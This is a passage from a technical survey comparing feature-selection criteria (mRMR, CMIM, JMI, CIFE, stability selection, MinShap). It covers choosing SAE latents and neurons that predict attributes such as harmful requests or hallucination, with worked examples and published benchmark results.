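| Fraud latent | Weapons latent | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.500 | 0.689 |
| Explosives latent | General latent with a gap | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.242 |
| Weaker neuron | Stronger neuron | 0.16 | 1.15 | −0.99 | 1.20 | 0.21 |

The third row is a case of splitting. Half of the harmful requests are about weapons and half are about fraud. One latent fires on exactly the weapons requests and the other on exactly the fraud requests, so together they identify every harmful request. The two latents share information because they never fire together, and mRMR subtracts this shared information as if it were repetition. A latent that agreed with the attribute on 81% of inputs, independently of the weapons latent within each class, would score 0.201. mRMR would select it before the fraud latent, although it adds less than a third as much information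 about the attribute.

Absorption makes the problem worse. In the fourth row, the general latent fires on 90% of harmful requests and the explosives latent fires on the other 10%. Adding the explosives latent would close the gap completely, but its mRMR score is only 0.007. With 1,000 labelled inputs, the best of 16,384 useless latents typically has an estimated relevance of 0.012 and shares almost no information with the general latent, so mRMR would usually rank that latent higher. A permutation threshold applied before mRMR would remove most useless latents and keep the explosives latent, whose relevance of 0.052 is well above the threshold of about 0.016. However, the explosives latent would still rank behind almost any other latent that passed.

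The last row describes two neurons whose activations are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The attribute raises the stronger neuron's average activation by 2 and the weaker one's by 1. Over all inputs, their correlation is 0.89, far above the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues use as a warning sign. Yet the best guess of the attribute is right 84.1% of the time with the stronger neuron alone and 91.3% with both. Within each class, most of the stronger neuron's variation is noise that the weaker one shares. Subtracting part of the weaker neuron's activation from the stronger one's removes much of that noise but only some of the signal.

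A low correlation doesn't guarantee new information either. Suppose a general latent matches the attribute perfectly, and a specific latent fires on 2% of the inputs with the attribute. Their correlation is only 0.10, but the specific latent adds no information about the attribute. mRMR correctly gives it a score of zero, because its relevance equals its overlap with the general latent.

Estimating the missing term requires labels, because one has to measure the overlap separately for inputs with and without the attribute. Criteria based on conditional information, such as CMIM, include this term and therefore need those labels.

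### Sparse regression and stability selection

Studies of hallucination-associated neurons handle overlap differently, using sparse probes like the L1-regularised one that Gurnee and colleagues tested, in which most weights are exactly zero. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each trivia question and labelled them by correctness. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output on the answer tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

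The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in six models. Classifiers trained on them had accuracies of 70.1% to 83.6% on trivia questions, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for equal numbers of random neurons. On questions about invented things, however, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 43.1% with the selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones.

A sparse regression evaluates neurons jointly, so it can use the weaker neuron in the last row of the table, which mRMR would reject. But it captures only linear relations, so it would still miss the neuron for sentiment.

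Duplicate neurons cause a different problem. If two neurons are identical, the classifier makes the same predictions whether it puts a weight of 2 on one of them or a weight of 1 on each. The absolute weights add up to 2 either way, so the L1 objective is the same for both solutions, and the result depends on the fitting algorithm. If the neurons are nearly identical, a small change in the data can change which one is kept.

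In one of three tests for this, Cavus and colleagues refitted the L1 classifier on resampled training data and compared the selected sets by their Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average index was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. Two sets of ten neurons with an index of 0.47 share about six.

They also fitted a classifier with an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights and so favours spreading weight over similar neurons. Only 1 of the 10 neurons chosen with L1 was among the top 10 under L2. In the other two cases, the overlap was 2 of 8 and 0 of 4. This is a weaker test of stability, since the two penalties would disagree about a cluster of similar neurons even with unlimited data.

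In the most convincing result, the neurons selected for biomedical questions and those selected for web questions did not overlap, yet the classifier trained on web questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical ones. The hallucination signal must therefore be available from more than one set of neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons predict hallucination but are not its only location. They tested only two models, both from the Gemma 3 4B family.

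Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to make the selection more stable. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write academic references from memory and looked for neurons that predict errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. Their classifier used an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a smaller L2 penalty. The L2 penalty favours keeping both of two identical neurons, because a weight of 1 on each gives a sum of squares of 2, while a weight of 2 on one gives 4.

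They then applied *stability selection*, fitting the model 20 times, each on a random half of the data, and keeping the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. They also removed neurons with negative weights, which left between 30 (for document identifiers) and 224 (for titles) of about 1.77 million. When they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, no neurons remained.

Chen and colleagues also quote a theoretical limit on the expected number of falsely selected neurons:

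E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here q is the average number selected per fit, π is the required share of fits and p is the number of candidates. With π = 0.6 and p of about 1.77 million, the limit is below 1 if each fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons. The underlying theorem assumes that irrelevant variables are interchangeable, which is doubtful for neurons in correlated groups, so the shuffled labels are better evidence. Neither check counts copies as false discoveries, because a copy of a predictive neuron is also predictive.

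Stability selection handles near-duplicate neurons differently depending on the penalty. Suppose five neurons are nearly identical and an L1 fit keeps one of them at random. Each would appear in about 20% of the fits, below the 60% threshold, so stability selection would drop all five even if they carried the strongest signal. An elastic net tends to keep similar neurons together, so all five can pass. This matters most when the goal is to remove the attribute.

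Keeping only neurons with positive weights can also mislead. Chen and colleagues take a positive weight to mean that higher activity goes with more hallucination. This holds for a single neuron, but not always for correlated neurons fitted together. In the last row of the table, the attribute raises the activity of both neurons, yet the best classifier gives them weights in the ratio 1.1 to −0.8, so a filter for positive weights would discard the weaker neuron.

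### MinShap

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) defines redundancy without any pairwise terms. It starts from the Shapley value, a widely used measure of feature importance from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average improvement in prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The paper shows why this average is a poor test of redundancy with an example in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two features add nothing, but all three Shapley values are positive (2/6, 5/6 and 11/6). MinShap instead takes the minimum over all orders, which gives 0, 0 and 1, and so selects only X₃.

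In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 samples, MinShap was more accurate than the Lasso (L1-penalised regression) in all four models tested. In three of the four, it matched stability selection with a stronger base method and took much less time. Applying it to an SAE would still take a lot of computation. With the 50 random orders used in the simulations, 16,384 latents would require fitting over 800,000 models, unless one uses an approximation such as replacing a missing feature with its average.

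Copies are a more basic difficulty. If prediction quality is measured in bits about A, the copies F1 and F2 each add nothing when the other is already present, so the minimum contribution of each is zero. In the four-feature example, MinShap would select only F3, with 0.278 bits, and drop the two best features. Zheng and Raskutti's definition of the correct set relies on a uniqueness assumption, which copies violate. mRMR avoids this problem at its first pick because it chooses one of the two before it computes any overlap.

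MinShap also assumes *null monotonicity*, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. For prediction, Zheng and Raskutti derive this from two conditions, including that the target does not influence the features. In a search for an attribute, the attribute often does influence the features. For example, the gender of the person in a photograph affects the activations. A feature that records only noise shared with another feature can then be useless alone but useful when combined with that other feature.

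For SAE latents, they define importance as the change in the network's output when a latent is restored while latents outside the chosen set are held at zero. This measures an effect on the model rather than information about a labelled attribute. They argue that null monotonicity should hold approximately because latents combine almost additively in the reconstruction, but acknowledge that interactions between latents can break it.

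The rest of the network may not be additive even though the reconstruction is. Suppose a model refuses only when two latents are both active, one for a dangerous substance and one for a request for instructions. Restoring the first latent has no effect while the second is missing but a large effect once it is present, which violates the assumption.

Their formal condition for latents avoids such cases, but taken literally, it implies that practically every latent that ever fires has nonzero importance, even one that exactly copies another. The condition requires a latent's importance to be zero exactly when restoring it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and restoring any latent that fires changes the reconstruction unless its output direction is zero.

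## Conditional relevance and the CMIM criterion

mRMR undervalues features like the fraud latent because it ignores how features depend on each other within a class. With enough labelled inputs, one could avoid this by computing the exact score from the chain rule, I(F;A|X_S), but the number of joint patterns to estimate doubles with every on/off feature selected.

Brown and colleagues tried the exact score on GISETTE, a handwriting dataset with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples, after dividing each feature into ten bins. After 13 picks, every remaining candidate had an estimated score of zero. The selected features had so many possible combinations of values that almost every example had its own, so these features appeared to determine the label and leave nothing for another feature to add. Of the ten features the researchers kept, two were noise features that the dataset's designers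 had added as decoys.

### Replacing the set with its members

Fleuret (2004), in *Fast Binary Feature Selection with Conditional Mutual Information*, compares the candidate with one selected feature at a time and keeps the worst result. This is conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM). The first pick is the feature with the highest relevance, and after that:

score(F) = min I(F;A|s), over every s in S

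A candidate scores well only if it adds information about A beyond what each selected feature provides on its own. If the set already contains a near-copy of the candidate, its score is close to zero. In 2003, Vidal-Naquet and Ullman proposed a criterion for computer vision that measures how much more informative each selected feature becomes when paired with the candidate. Brown and colleagues show that this is the same score.

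For on/off latents, each term needs a table with only eight cells, however many features are in the set. For neurons divided into ten bins, the table has 200 cells, so 5,000 labelled answers give an average of 25 examples per cell.

In the four-feature example, with F1 selected, F3 scores 0.105 bits and F2 and F4 both score 0. CMIM therefore selects F3, as mRMR does, and the two methods even give F3 the same score. To see why, expand the information that F carries about A and s together by the chain rule in both orders:

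I(F;s) + I(F;A|s) = I(F;A) + I(F;s|A)

Moving I(F;s) to the right-hand side gives the formula from the previous section, in which I(F;A|s) equals the mRMR score plus the within-class dependence I(F;s|A). This dependence is zero for F1 and F3.

With one feature selected, the CMIM and mRMR scores are equal exactly when the candidate and that feature are independent given A. Otherwise the CMIM score is higher. Macedo, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information*, construct an extreme case. X and Y are independent normal variables, and the attribute is present when X + 199.985Y is at least zero. X is already selected, and one of the candidates is X − 0.01Y. This candidate is almost a copy of X, but subtracting one from the other isolates Y, so together they determine the attribute. CMIM gives the candidate a score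 of 1 bit, but mRMR gives it −6.6 bits and selects another candidate, a random coin flip. The best guess of the attribute from the features mRMR selects is still wrong 49.8% of the time.

From the third pick on, CMIM and mRMR scores can differ even when all features are independent given A, because CMIM subtracts the largest overlap with a selected feature and mRMR subtracts the average. For example, mRMR selected the copy at the sixth pick, after F1 and four features like F3. Under CMIM, the copy still scores 0 at that point, and a fifth feature like F3 scores 0.105.

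### The fast algorithm and its erratum

The simple implementation of CMIM stores one score per feature, starting with the feature's relevance. After each selection, it computes every remaining candidate's conditional information given the new feature and lowers the stored score to that value if it is smaller. Choosing ten of 16,384 latents this way takes about as many estimates as choosing them with mRMR.

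Fleuret's faster version uses the fact that stored scores can only fall. If a candidate's old score is already below the best score found in the current round, updating it cannot change the outcome. The procedure is:

1. Compute the relevance of every feature, store it as the feature's score, and select the highest.
2. For the next pick, go through the remaining candidates one by one, keeping a record of the best fully updated score so far in this round.
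3. If a candidate's stored score is no higher than that, skip it.
4. Otherwise, compare the candidate with the selected features it has not yet been compared with, one at a time, lowering its score where needed. Stop as soon as the score is no longer above the best.
5. If the candidate is fully updated and still above the best, it becomes the new best. At the end of the round, select the best candidate and return to step 2.

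Suppose the first candidate has an updated score of 0.02 and the second has an old score of 0.005. Because CMIM scores cannot rise as features are selected, the second score does not need updating yet, and may never need it. The score of a near-copy of a selected feature drops close to zero when it is updated, and the feature is rarely examined again. This shortcut selects exactly the same features as the simple version. It does not work for mRMR, whose scores can rise when a newly selected feature lowers the average overlap.

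Fleuret's abstract claims a tenth of a second for selecting 50 of about 40,000 features from 500 examples, on a 1 GHz computer. The timings in the paper itself are 255 milliseconds for the fast version and 18,800 for the simple one. On a second dataset, with 139,351 features and 1,909 examples, selecting ten features took 1.4 seconds instead of 157. For the first dataset, the number of conditional estimates fell from 4,346,496 to 54,928, or about 1.25 per feature. (The larger number is exactly 99 per feature, so these counts seem to come from runs that selected 100 features.)

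In 2007 Fleuret added an erratum, after Daniel Naiman noticed that the algorithms do not compute the published formula. Because the stored scores start at the relevance and can only fall, what the code computes from the second pick on is

score(F) = min { I(F;A), min I(F;A|s) over every s in S }

The two versions differ when a candidate is more informative in combination with every selected feature than it is alone. The code then scores it by its relevance and ignores the extra information. Here are both versions for the examples from the previous section, in bits and with one feature selected, where the formula gives the exact amount added:

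| Candidate | Already selected | mRMR | CMIM, formula | CMIM, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | F1 | −0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| F3 | F1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Fraud latent | Weapons latent | 0.189 | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| Explosives latent | General latent with a gap | 0.007 | 0.242 | 0.052 |
| Weaker neuron | Stronger neuron | −0.99 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Even the code's version clearly improves on mRMR in the last three rows. The explosives latent, for instance, scores well above the 0.012 bits that the best of 16,384 useless latents typically reaches with 1,000 inputs. But the code would fail on the example by Macedo and colleagues, who analysed the formula. By itself, X − 0.01Y carries only about 0.00001 bits about the attribute, so its score would be indistinguishable from noise in any realistic sample. For the same reason, the code cannot give a high score to a feature that is informative only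 in an exclusive-or with another.

Users of a software library should therefore check which version it contains. An implementation of the formula can still use the fast search. At the second pick, it replaces every stored relevance with the conditional information given the first feature. This takes one extra pass over the candidates, and scores can only fall afterward.

### Fleuret's experiments

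Fleuret tested CMIM on two tasks with binary features. The first was distinguishing faces from background in 28 × 28 pixel images. The features were 43,904 edge detectors, one for each combination of pixel, direction (eight) and tolerance for the edge's exact position (seven), so many were near-copies. Each run used 500 training and 500 test images, and the results are averages over 25 runs with 50 selected features. Fleuret also repeated this task with 5% of the training labels flipped.

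The second task was to predict which of 1,909 chemical compounds bind to thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting. Only 42 do. Some of the other methods were too slow for all 139,351 features, so Fleuret took a random 2,500 and selected ten from those. Errors for this task are the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

He compared CMIM with five other ways to select features:

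- random choice
- ranking by relevance
- decision trees, keeping the features that appear near the top of 50 trees
- the fast correlation-based filter (FCBF), which drops a feature if a better predictor of the attribute shares at least as much information with it as the attribute does
- AdaBoost, which adds features one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that are still misclassified.

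These are the test errors with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent given the class:

| Selection method | Faces | Faces, 5% of labels flipped | Thrombin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIM | 1.52% | 1.95% | 11.72% |
| FCBF | 2.13% | 2.39% | 19.22% |
| Decision trees | 3.28% | 3.62% | 13.90% |
| AdaBoost | 3.51% | 9.46% | 13.60% |
| Relevance ranking | 8.54% | 8.59% | 23.35% |
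| Random choice | 24.77% | 24.99% | 40.13% |

The comparison with relevance ranking is the most informative because the two methods differ only in whether their scores take the already selected features into account. Taking them into account reduces the error on faces by more than four fifths. Fleuret's explanation is that edges around the eyebrows and mouth are the most face-specific and are numerous enough to fill a ranking by themselves.

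Naive Bayes probably exaggerates the benefit of CMIM, since it counts the evidence from two nearly identical features twice. A support vector machine, which can adjust for overlap, had an error on faces of 5.67% with relevance ranking and 1.12% with CMIM. This gap is smaller than with naive Bayes but still large. With the support vector machine, the features AdaBoost selected were nearly as good as CMIM's on faces (1.21%) and slightly better on thrombin (12.99% against 13.65%).

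The thrombin results are less certain. Fleuret's error estimates assume independent samples, but the 25 runs reuse the same 42 binding compounds, and a test set of 100 compounds contains only about two that bind. In a public competition on the same data, CMIM with naive Bayes had an error of 12.46%, while the winning entry had 5.47%. When labels were noisy and the classifier was a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, AdaBoost's features gave an error of 8.23% and CMIM's gave 9.32%, so the paper overstates its results when it describes CMIM as the best selection method for every classifier with noisy labels.

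Fleuret did not test mRMR. Brown and colleagues later compared nine criteria, including both CMIM and mRMR, on 15 datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier. By accuracy, CMIM had an average rank of 4.5, behind mRMR at 3.6 but ahead of relevance ranking at 5.4. On GISETTE it had the lowest error of all, 2.86%, with mRMR almost level at 2.94%. (The exact score had 8.06%, though with 10 features to CMIM's 140.)

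CMIM and mRMR differed sharply only on MADELON, an artificial dataset whose features have to be evaluated jointly. There mRMR had an error of 35.83%, and more than 80% of the features it selected were decoys. CMIM selected no decoys and had an error of 11.83%. But ranking features by relevance alone had a slightly lower error, 10.78%, so CMIM's advantage over mRMR on this dataset comes from avoiding mRMR's redundancy penalty and not from finding features that work together.

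### What the minimum misses as the set grows

Macedo and colleagues prove that if one selected feature determines a candidate, CMIM gives the candidate a score of zero, and the score stays zero however many more features are selected. They find no such guarantee for the other seven criteria they examine. CMIM's guarantee does not cover a candidate that is redundant with several selected features together but not with any one of them alone.

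A latent that fires exactly when F1 and F3 both fire adds nothing once both are in the set. But it adds 0.052 bits to F1 alone and 0.179 bits to F3 alone, so CMIM gives it a score of 0.052 and would select it before a latent that really adds 0.04 bits.

Redundancy can also build up gradually. Suppose again that there are many features like F3, all independent given A. Once F1 is selected, CMIM scores each of them at 0.105 bits, no matter how many of them it has already selected. After F1 and six of them, only 0.099 bits of uncertainty about A remain, so the next feature's score is higher than the total left to learn. That feature actually adds 0.022 bits. As Macedo and colleagues point out, the scores therefore no longer indicate when to stop. The number of features has to be fixed in advance or chosen by accuracy on new inputs.

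The minimum can be lower or higher than the information that a candidate adds to the whole set, so it is not an upper bound in general, although *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) calls it one. Fleuret describes how CMIM fails when the inputs with the attribute are a mixture of two groups and one group is much larger. It keeps choosing features for the larger group as long as independent ones remain.

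For example, suppose half of all requests are harmful, and 90% of the harmful ones are about weapons and 10% about fraud. Many noisy latents fire on 80% of weapons requests and 20% of all others, independently of each other given the type of request. Another latent fires on exactly the fraud requests. After the first pick, each remaining noisy latent scores 0.139 bits, while the fraud latent scores 0.092 with the formula and 0.052 with the code. These scores do not change as more noisy latents are selected, so CMIM selects all of them before the fraud latent. If there are enough noisy latents to identify weapons requests almost perfectly, the last ones selected add almost no information, while the fraud latent would add about 0.242 bits. A monitor built from the selected features could have high average accuracy and still miss nearly all fraud.

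According to Fleuret, AdaBoost and decision trees handle this case better because the fraud requests soon become the main source of remaining errors. He suggests giving difficult examples more weight in CMIM too. But mislabelled examples are also difficult, so they would get more weight as well. This is why AdaBoost's features did so badly with naive Bayes after 5% of the labels were flipped.

Another option is to replace the minimum with the mean. Vergara and Estévez report that this variant, CMIM-2, generally did better than CMIM on artificial and benchmark data. Macedo and colleagues note that it is the same criterion as joint mutual information (JMI), which had the best average rank, 2.6, in the comparison by Brown and colleagues. *Estimators for Multivariate Information Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2018) reports that CMIM and CMIM-2 performed almost identically on synthetic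 data with five relevant features when they used the paper's proposed estimator.

Averaging does not help with the fraud latent, since every noisy latent gives it the same score. It also loses the guarantee that a copy of a selected feature scores zero. If F1 and four features like F3 were already selected, F2, the copy of F1, would average about 0.29 bits, while a fifth feature like F3 would average 0.17. F2 would therefore enter the set, as it does under mRMR. This is a reason for an auditor with a small budget and an SAE full of near-duplicates to prefer the minimum.

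## What the pairwise criteria assume

Battiti's score, mRMR, CMIM and JMI began as hand-designed formulas, each balancing relevance and overlap differently. Brown and colleagues instead started from a standard statistical objective, derived the exact score from it, and asked which assumptions about the data would turn that score into each published criterion.

### Splitting the likelihood of the labels

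The objective is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct labels. Let q be a classifier that uses only the selected features. Its average log-likelihood over N labelled inputs is

ℓ = (1/N) Σ log₂ q(aᵢ | selected features of input i)

where aᵢ is the label of input i. Inside the logarithm, Brown and colleagues multiply and divide by p(a|x_S), the true probability of the label given the selected features, and then by p(a|x), its true probability given all features. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and with many inputs the result is

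−ℓ ≈ E[log₂ p(a|x_S) / q(a|x_S)] + I(rest; A | X_S) + H(A | all features)

The expectation E[…] measures the classifier's misfit and is zero if its probabilities are exactly right given the features it has. I(rest; A | X_S) is the information about A that the unselected features would add to the selected ones. H(A | all features) does not depend on the selection.

In the four-feature example, suppose a monitor uses only F1 and always assigns 99% probability to F1 being right, although F1 is right only 90% of the time. Its −ℓ is 0.677 bits. Overconfidence accounts for 0.208 bits, leaving out F3 accounts for 0.105, and the other 0.364 would remain whichever features were selected.

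By the chain rule, reducing the information left behind is the same as increasing I(X_S;A). Adding the feature with the largest I(F;A|X_S) therefore raises the likelihood as much as any single addition can, if the misfit stays the same. Brown and colleagues call this the filter assumption, which is that one can choose good features first and deal with the classifier afterwards.

Selecting the sentiment neuron reduces the information left behind by 0.278 bits, but logistic regression cannot use the neuron, so the misfit grows by 0.278 bits and the likelihood does not change. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable and Accurate Online Feature Selection for Big Data*, treat the misfit as vanishing when there is enough data. That is reasonable for them because they estimate the probabilities by counting, but more data would not help a logistic regression here.

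### From the exact score to pairs

The exact score has the same three parts as the formula for one selected feature, with the whole set X_S in place of s:

I(F;A|X_S) = I(F;A) − I(F;X_S) + I(F;X_S|A)

The last two parts are hard to estimate because they involve every selected feature at once. To break them into pairs, Brown and colleagues assume that for every candidate F

p(x_S | f) = Π p(s | f)

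p(x_S | f, a) = Π p(s | f, a)

where each product runs over the selected features. In words, the selected features are independent of each other once F is known, and also once both F and A are known. The entropy of independent variables is the sum of their entropies, so the overlap with the set becomes a sum of overlaps with its members, plus an amount that is the same for every candidate. The same happens to the within-class dependence. Dropping the constants leaves

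score(F) = I(F;A) − Σ I(F;s) + Σ I(F;s|A)

Lin and Tang had published this score in 2006 as conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE). Most of the other criteria follow from putting a weight on each sum:

score(F) = I(F;A) − β Σ I(F;s) + γ Σ I(F;s|A)

Setting γ to 0 is correct if every pair of features is independent among inputs with the same value of A, and setting β to 0 is correct if every pair is independent overall. A weight between 0 and 1 expresses partial belief in the corresponding independence assumption, as if some of the dependence measured in the sample were noise.

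| Criterion | β | γ | What it assumes about pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by relevance | 0 | 0 | They are independent, both overall and within each class |
| Battiti's score | set by the user | 0 | They are independent within each class; β says how far to trust their overall dependence |
| mRMR | 1/\|S\| | 0 | They are independent within each class, and their overall dependence deserves less trust as the set grows |
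| JMI | 1/\|S\| | 1/\|S\| | Both kinds of dependence deserve less trust as the set grows |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | Both kinds of dependence are real and count in full |
| CMIM | non-linear | non-linear | Only the selected feature with the largest I(F;s) − I(F;s\|A) matters |

CMIM does not fit the formula because it takes a maximum instead of a sum. It still uses only pairwise statistics, but Brown and colleagues could not give it an equally clear probabilistic meaning. They also correct the original mRMR paper's claim that mRMR is equivalent to the exact score. mRMR has no term for within-class dependence, so the two cannot be equivalent in general.

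JMI looks different in its original form, which Yang and Moody proposed in 1999. A candidate's score is the information that it carries together with each selected feature, added up:

score(F) = Σ I(F,s;A), summed over every s in S

By the chain rule, each term equals I(s;A) + I(F;A|s), and I(s;A) is the same for every candidate. JMI therefore ranks candidates by the average of I(F;A|s) over the selected features s. With F1 selected in the four-feature example, pairing it with F3 gives 0.636 bits, while pairing it with its copy or with the coin gives 0.531 bits.

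*A New Perspective for Information Theoretic Feature Selection* (Brown, 2009) had reached the same two-weight formula differently, by writing I(X_S;A) as a sum over all subsets of the features, with one term for each single feature, pair, triple and so on. Keeping only the terms for single features and pairs gives CIFE. This expansion makes clear that all these criteria ignore anything that appears only when three or more features are considered together.

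### Two assumptions that rarely hold together

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016), in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection*, object that the two independence conditions behind the pairwise form are almost never both true. Two selected features that respond to A tend to vary together because of it. Even if they are independent once A is known, they will usually be dependent when only F is known.

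For a binary attribute A, both conditions can hold only if, at any given value of F, at most one selected feature carries further information about A. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan describe the case in which A affects the selected features only through F. In that case, F would be more informative than the whole selected set, so a greedy search should have picked it first.

A similar problem affects ranking by relevance. F1 and F3 are independent within each class, but both are related to A, so they have a correlation of 0.48 overall. Two features that are both relevant to a binary attribute can never be independent in both senses. Taken literally, the assumptions behind the ranking therefore allow only one relevant feature. (The ranking can still be right if the two kinds of dependence happen to cancel.)

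How much does this matter? Suppose the selected set consists of F1 and two features like F3, each of which agrees with A 80% of the time independently of the others given A. These are the scores for the fourth pick, in bits:

| Criterion | Another feature like F3 | F2, the copy of F1 | F4, the coin | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information really added | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | Feature like F3 |
| Ranking by relevance | 0.278 | 0.531 | 0 | Copy |
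| Battiti, β = 1 | −0.086 | −0.816 | 0 | Coin |
| CIFE | −0.086 | −0.347 | 0 | Coin |
| mRMR | 0.157 | 0.082 | 0 | Feature like F3 |
| JMI | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0 | Copy |
| CMIM | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | Feature like F3 |

CIFE follows the derivation most closely, but it selects a feature that is just a coin flip. Features like F3 overlap because they all reflect A, and CIFE subtracts this shared information again for every pair. Averaging keeps the penalty from growing with the size of the set, so mRMR and JMI still give the useful feature a positive score. The factor 1/|S| is a practical correction for an assumption that fails, and it does not come from the derivation.

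JMI selects the copy because averaging gives less weight to the comparison with F1. The copy would have scored higher even at the third pick, by 0.179 to 0.144.

### Sparse latents are not independent latents

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains, but not independence between latents. Sparsity often reduces independence, since latents that result from splitting may almost never fire together.

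Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and ten latents divide the harmful ones equally, with no overlap. Nine of the latents have been selected. Adding the tenth would identify every harmful request, a gain of 0.242 bits. CIFE scores it at 0.090, JMI and CMIM (by its published formula) at 0.056, and mRMR at 0.048. A pairwise score compares the tenth latent with one selected latent at a time. When that one is off, any of the other eight could still be on, so the tenth seems to explain only a small part of what is unknown.

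This error has the opposite sign from the one in the table above. JMI overestimates what another noisy general latent would add (0.157 bits instead of 0.064) and underestimates the last piece of a split attribute by a factor of four. When an SAE contains both kinds of latents for one attribute, as it can, JMI favours the noisy general ones. An auditor who stops when scores become small could also stop too early and miss a tenth of the harmful requests.

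Setting γ = 0 assumes that features are independent of each other within each class. The hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected also violate this assumption, because they vary together with other neurons within a class.

### What happened on real data

A criterion can still select good features when its assumptions are false, so the comparison of nine criteria by Brown and colleagues is a useful check. Their 15 main datasets had 13 to 256 features and 32 to 6,435 examples. They divided continuous features into five equal-width bins and chose a nearest-neighbour classifier because it makes few assumptions.

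They measured stability as well as accuracy. For each dataset, they drew 50 bootstrap samples (random samples of the examples, with replacement), selected features on each, and compared the selected sets in pairs. If two sets of k features out of n have r in common, their consistency is

C = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only as much as expected by chance. With ten picks from 16,384 latents, chance overlap is negligible, so two sets that share six latents have a consistency of 0.60. Replacing a latent with its copy lowers the index as much as replacing it with an unrelated latent. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a measure that accounts for similarity between features, and the results were broadly the same.

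Ranking by relevance was the most stable, followed by JMI. Battiti's score and CIFE were among the least stable. One would expect this if averaging smooths out errors in the individual estimates. The table gives average ranks over the 15 datasets, where lower is better, and error rates on the two larger datasets, GISETTE and MADELON. The combined rank depends on how many other criteria were better in both accuracy and stability.

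| Criterion | Accuracy rank | Combined rank | GISETTE error | MADELON error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by relevance | 5.4 | 2.3 | 4.18% | 10.78% |
| Battiti, β = 1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 42.00% | 46.06% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 4.8 | 6.85% | 9.50% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.94% | 35.83% |
| JMI | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.51% | 9.50% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.86% | 11.83% |

On most datasets, keeping the penalty in proportion to relevance mattered more than including within-class dependence. Battiti's score does neither, and 58.5% of the features it selected on GISETTE were decoys. The exception was MADELON, where CIFE, which does no averaging, did as well as JMI, and mRMR failed because it has no within-class term.

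Brown and colleagues recommend JMI for its balance of accuracy and stability, CMIM when speed matters, and ranking by relevance when data are extremely scarce. But the case for JMI over its closest competitors is modest. At 99% confidence, it was more accurate than only Battiti's score and an experimental criterion with β = 0 and γ = 1. On five gene-expression datasets with 60 to 96 examples each, no criterion was clearly best, and on one of them the best and worst criteria differed by only three examples.

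Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan later tested mRMR, JMI and CMIM on 17 datasets, mostly with a linear support vector machine, and averaged the error over sets of 10 to 100 features. mRMR had the lowest error on eight datasets, CMIM on five and JMI on three, and mRMR and JMI tied on the remaining one. Most differences were small, but there were large ones on MADELON, where mRMR again did badly (30.8% error, against 15.3% for JMI), and on Semeion, where CMIM's error was 16.3% and the other two were above 23%.

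Brown's earlier experiments also suggest that the best weights depend on the data. JMI and CIFE did best on an artificial task with strong interactions, in which three bits determine which of eight other bits is the answer. On two gene-expression datasets, CIFE overfitted severely when there were few examples. Brown then tried a grid of weights and found the lowest errors at β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 on one of these datasets and at β = 0.6 and γ = 0.8 on the other, pairs that no published criterion uses.

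None of these datasets consists of neural network activations, and equal-width bins suit sparse latents poorly. Preferring JMI is therefore a reasonable starting point for latents, but some SAEs contain many near-copies, which are a specific reason to doubt that preference.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Even with the exact score, Brown and colleagues note, greedy search may miss the best set. There is one condition under which it cannot miss by much, which is that all features are independent given A. In that case, the information that F adds to a selected set is

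I(F;A|X_S) = H(F|X_S) − H(F|A)

The second entropy does not depend on the set, and the first can only fall as the set grows. Each feature therefore adds less the later it joins. Functions with this property are called submodular, and in 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a general bound for greedy search on them. Applied to feature selection, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let I* be the information in the best possible set of k features, and let I(X_S;A) be the information selected so far.
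2. Adding all k features of the best set at once would close the gap I* − I(X_S;A), because extra features never reduce information.
3. Since later additions contribute less, the amounts that these k features would each add now sum to at least the gap. At least one of them must add 1/k of it.
4. Greedy search picks the feature that adds the most, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × I*.

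Greedy search therefore finds at least 75% of the best possible information when it selects two features, and at least 65% when it selects ten. For any k, the share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The guarantee still holds when some features are exact copies of others, even though copies are not independent given A, because a copy of a selected feature adds no information at later steps.

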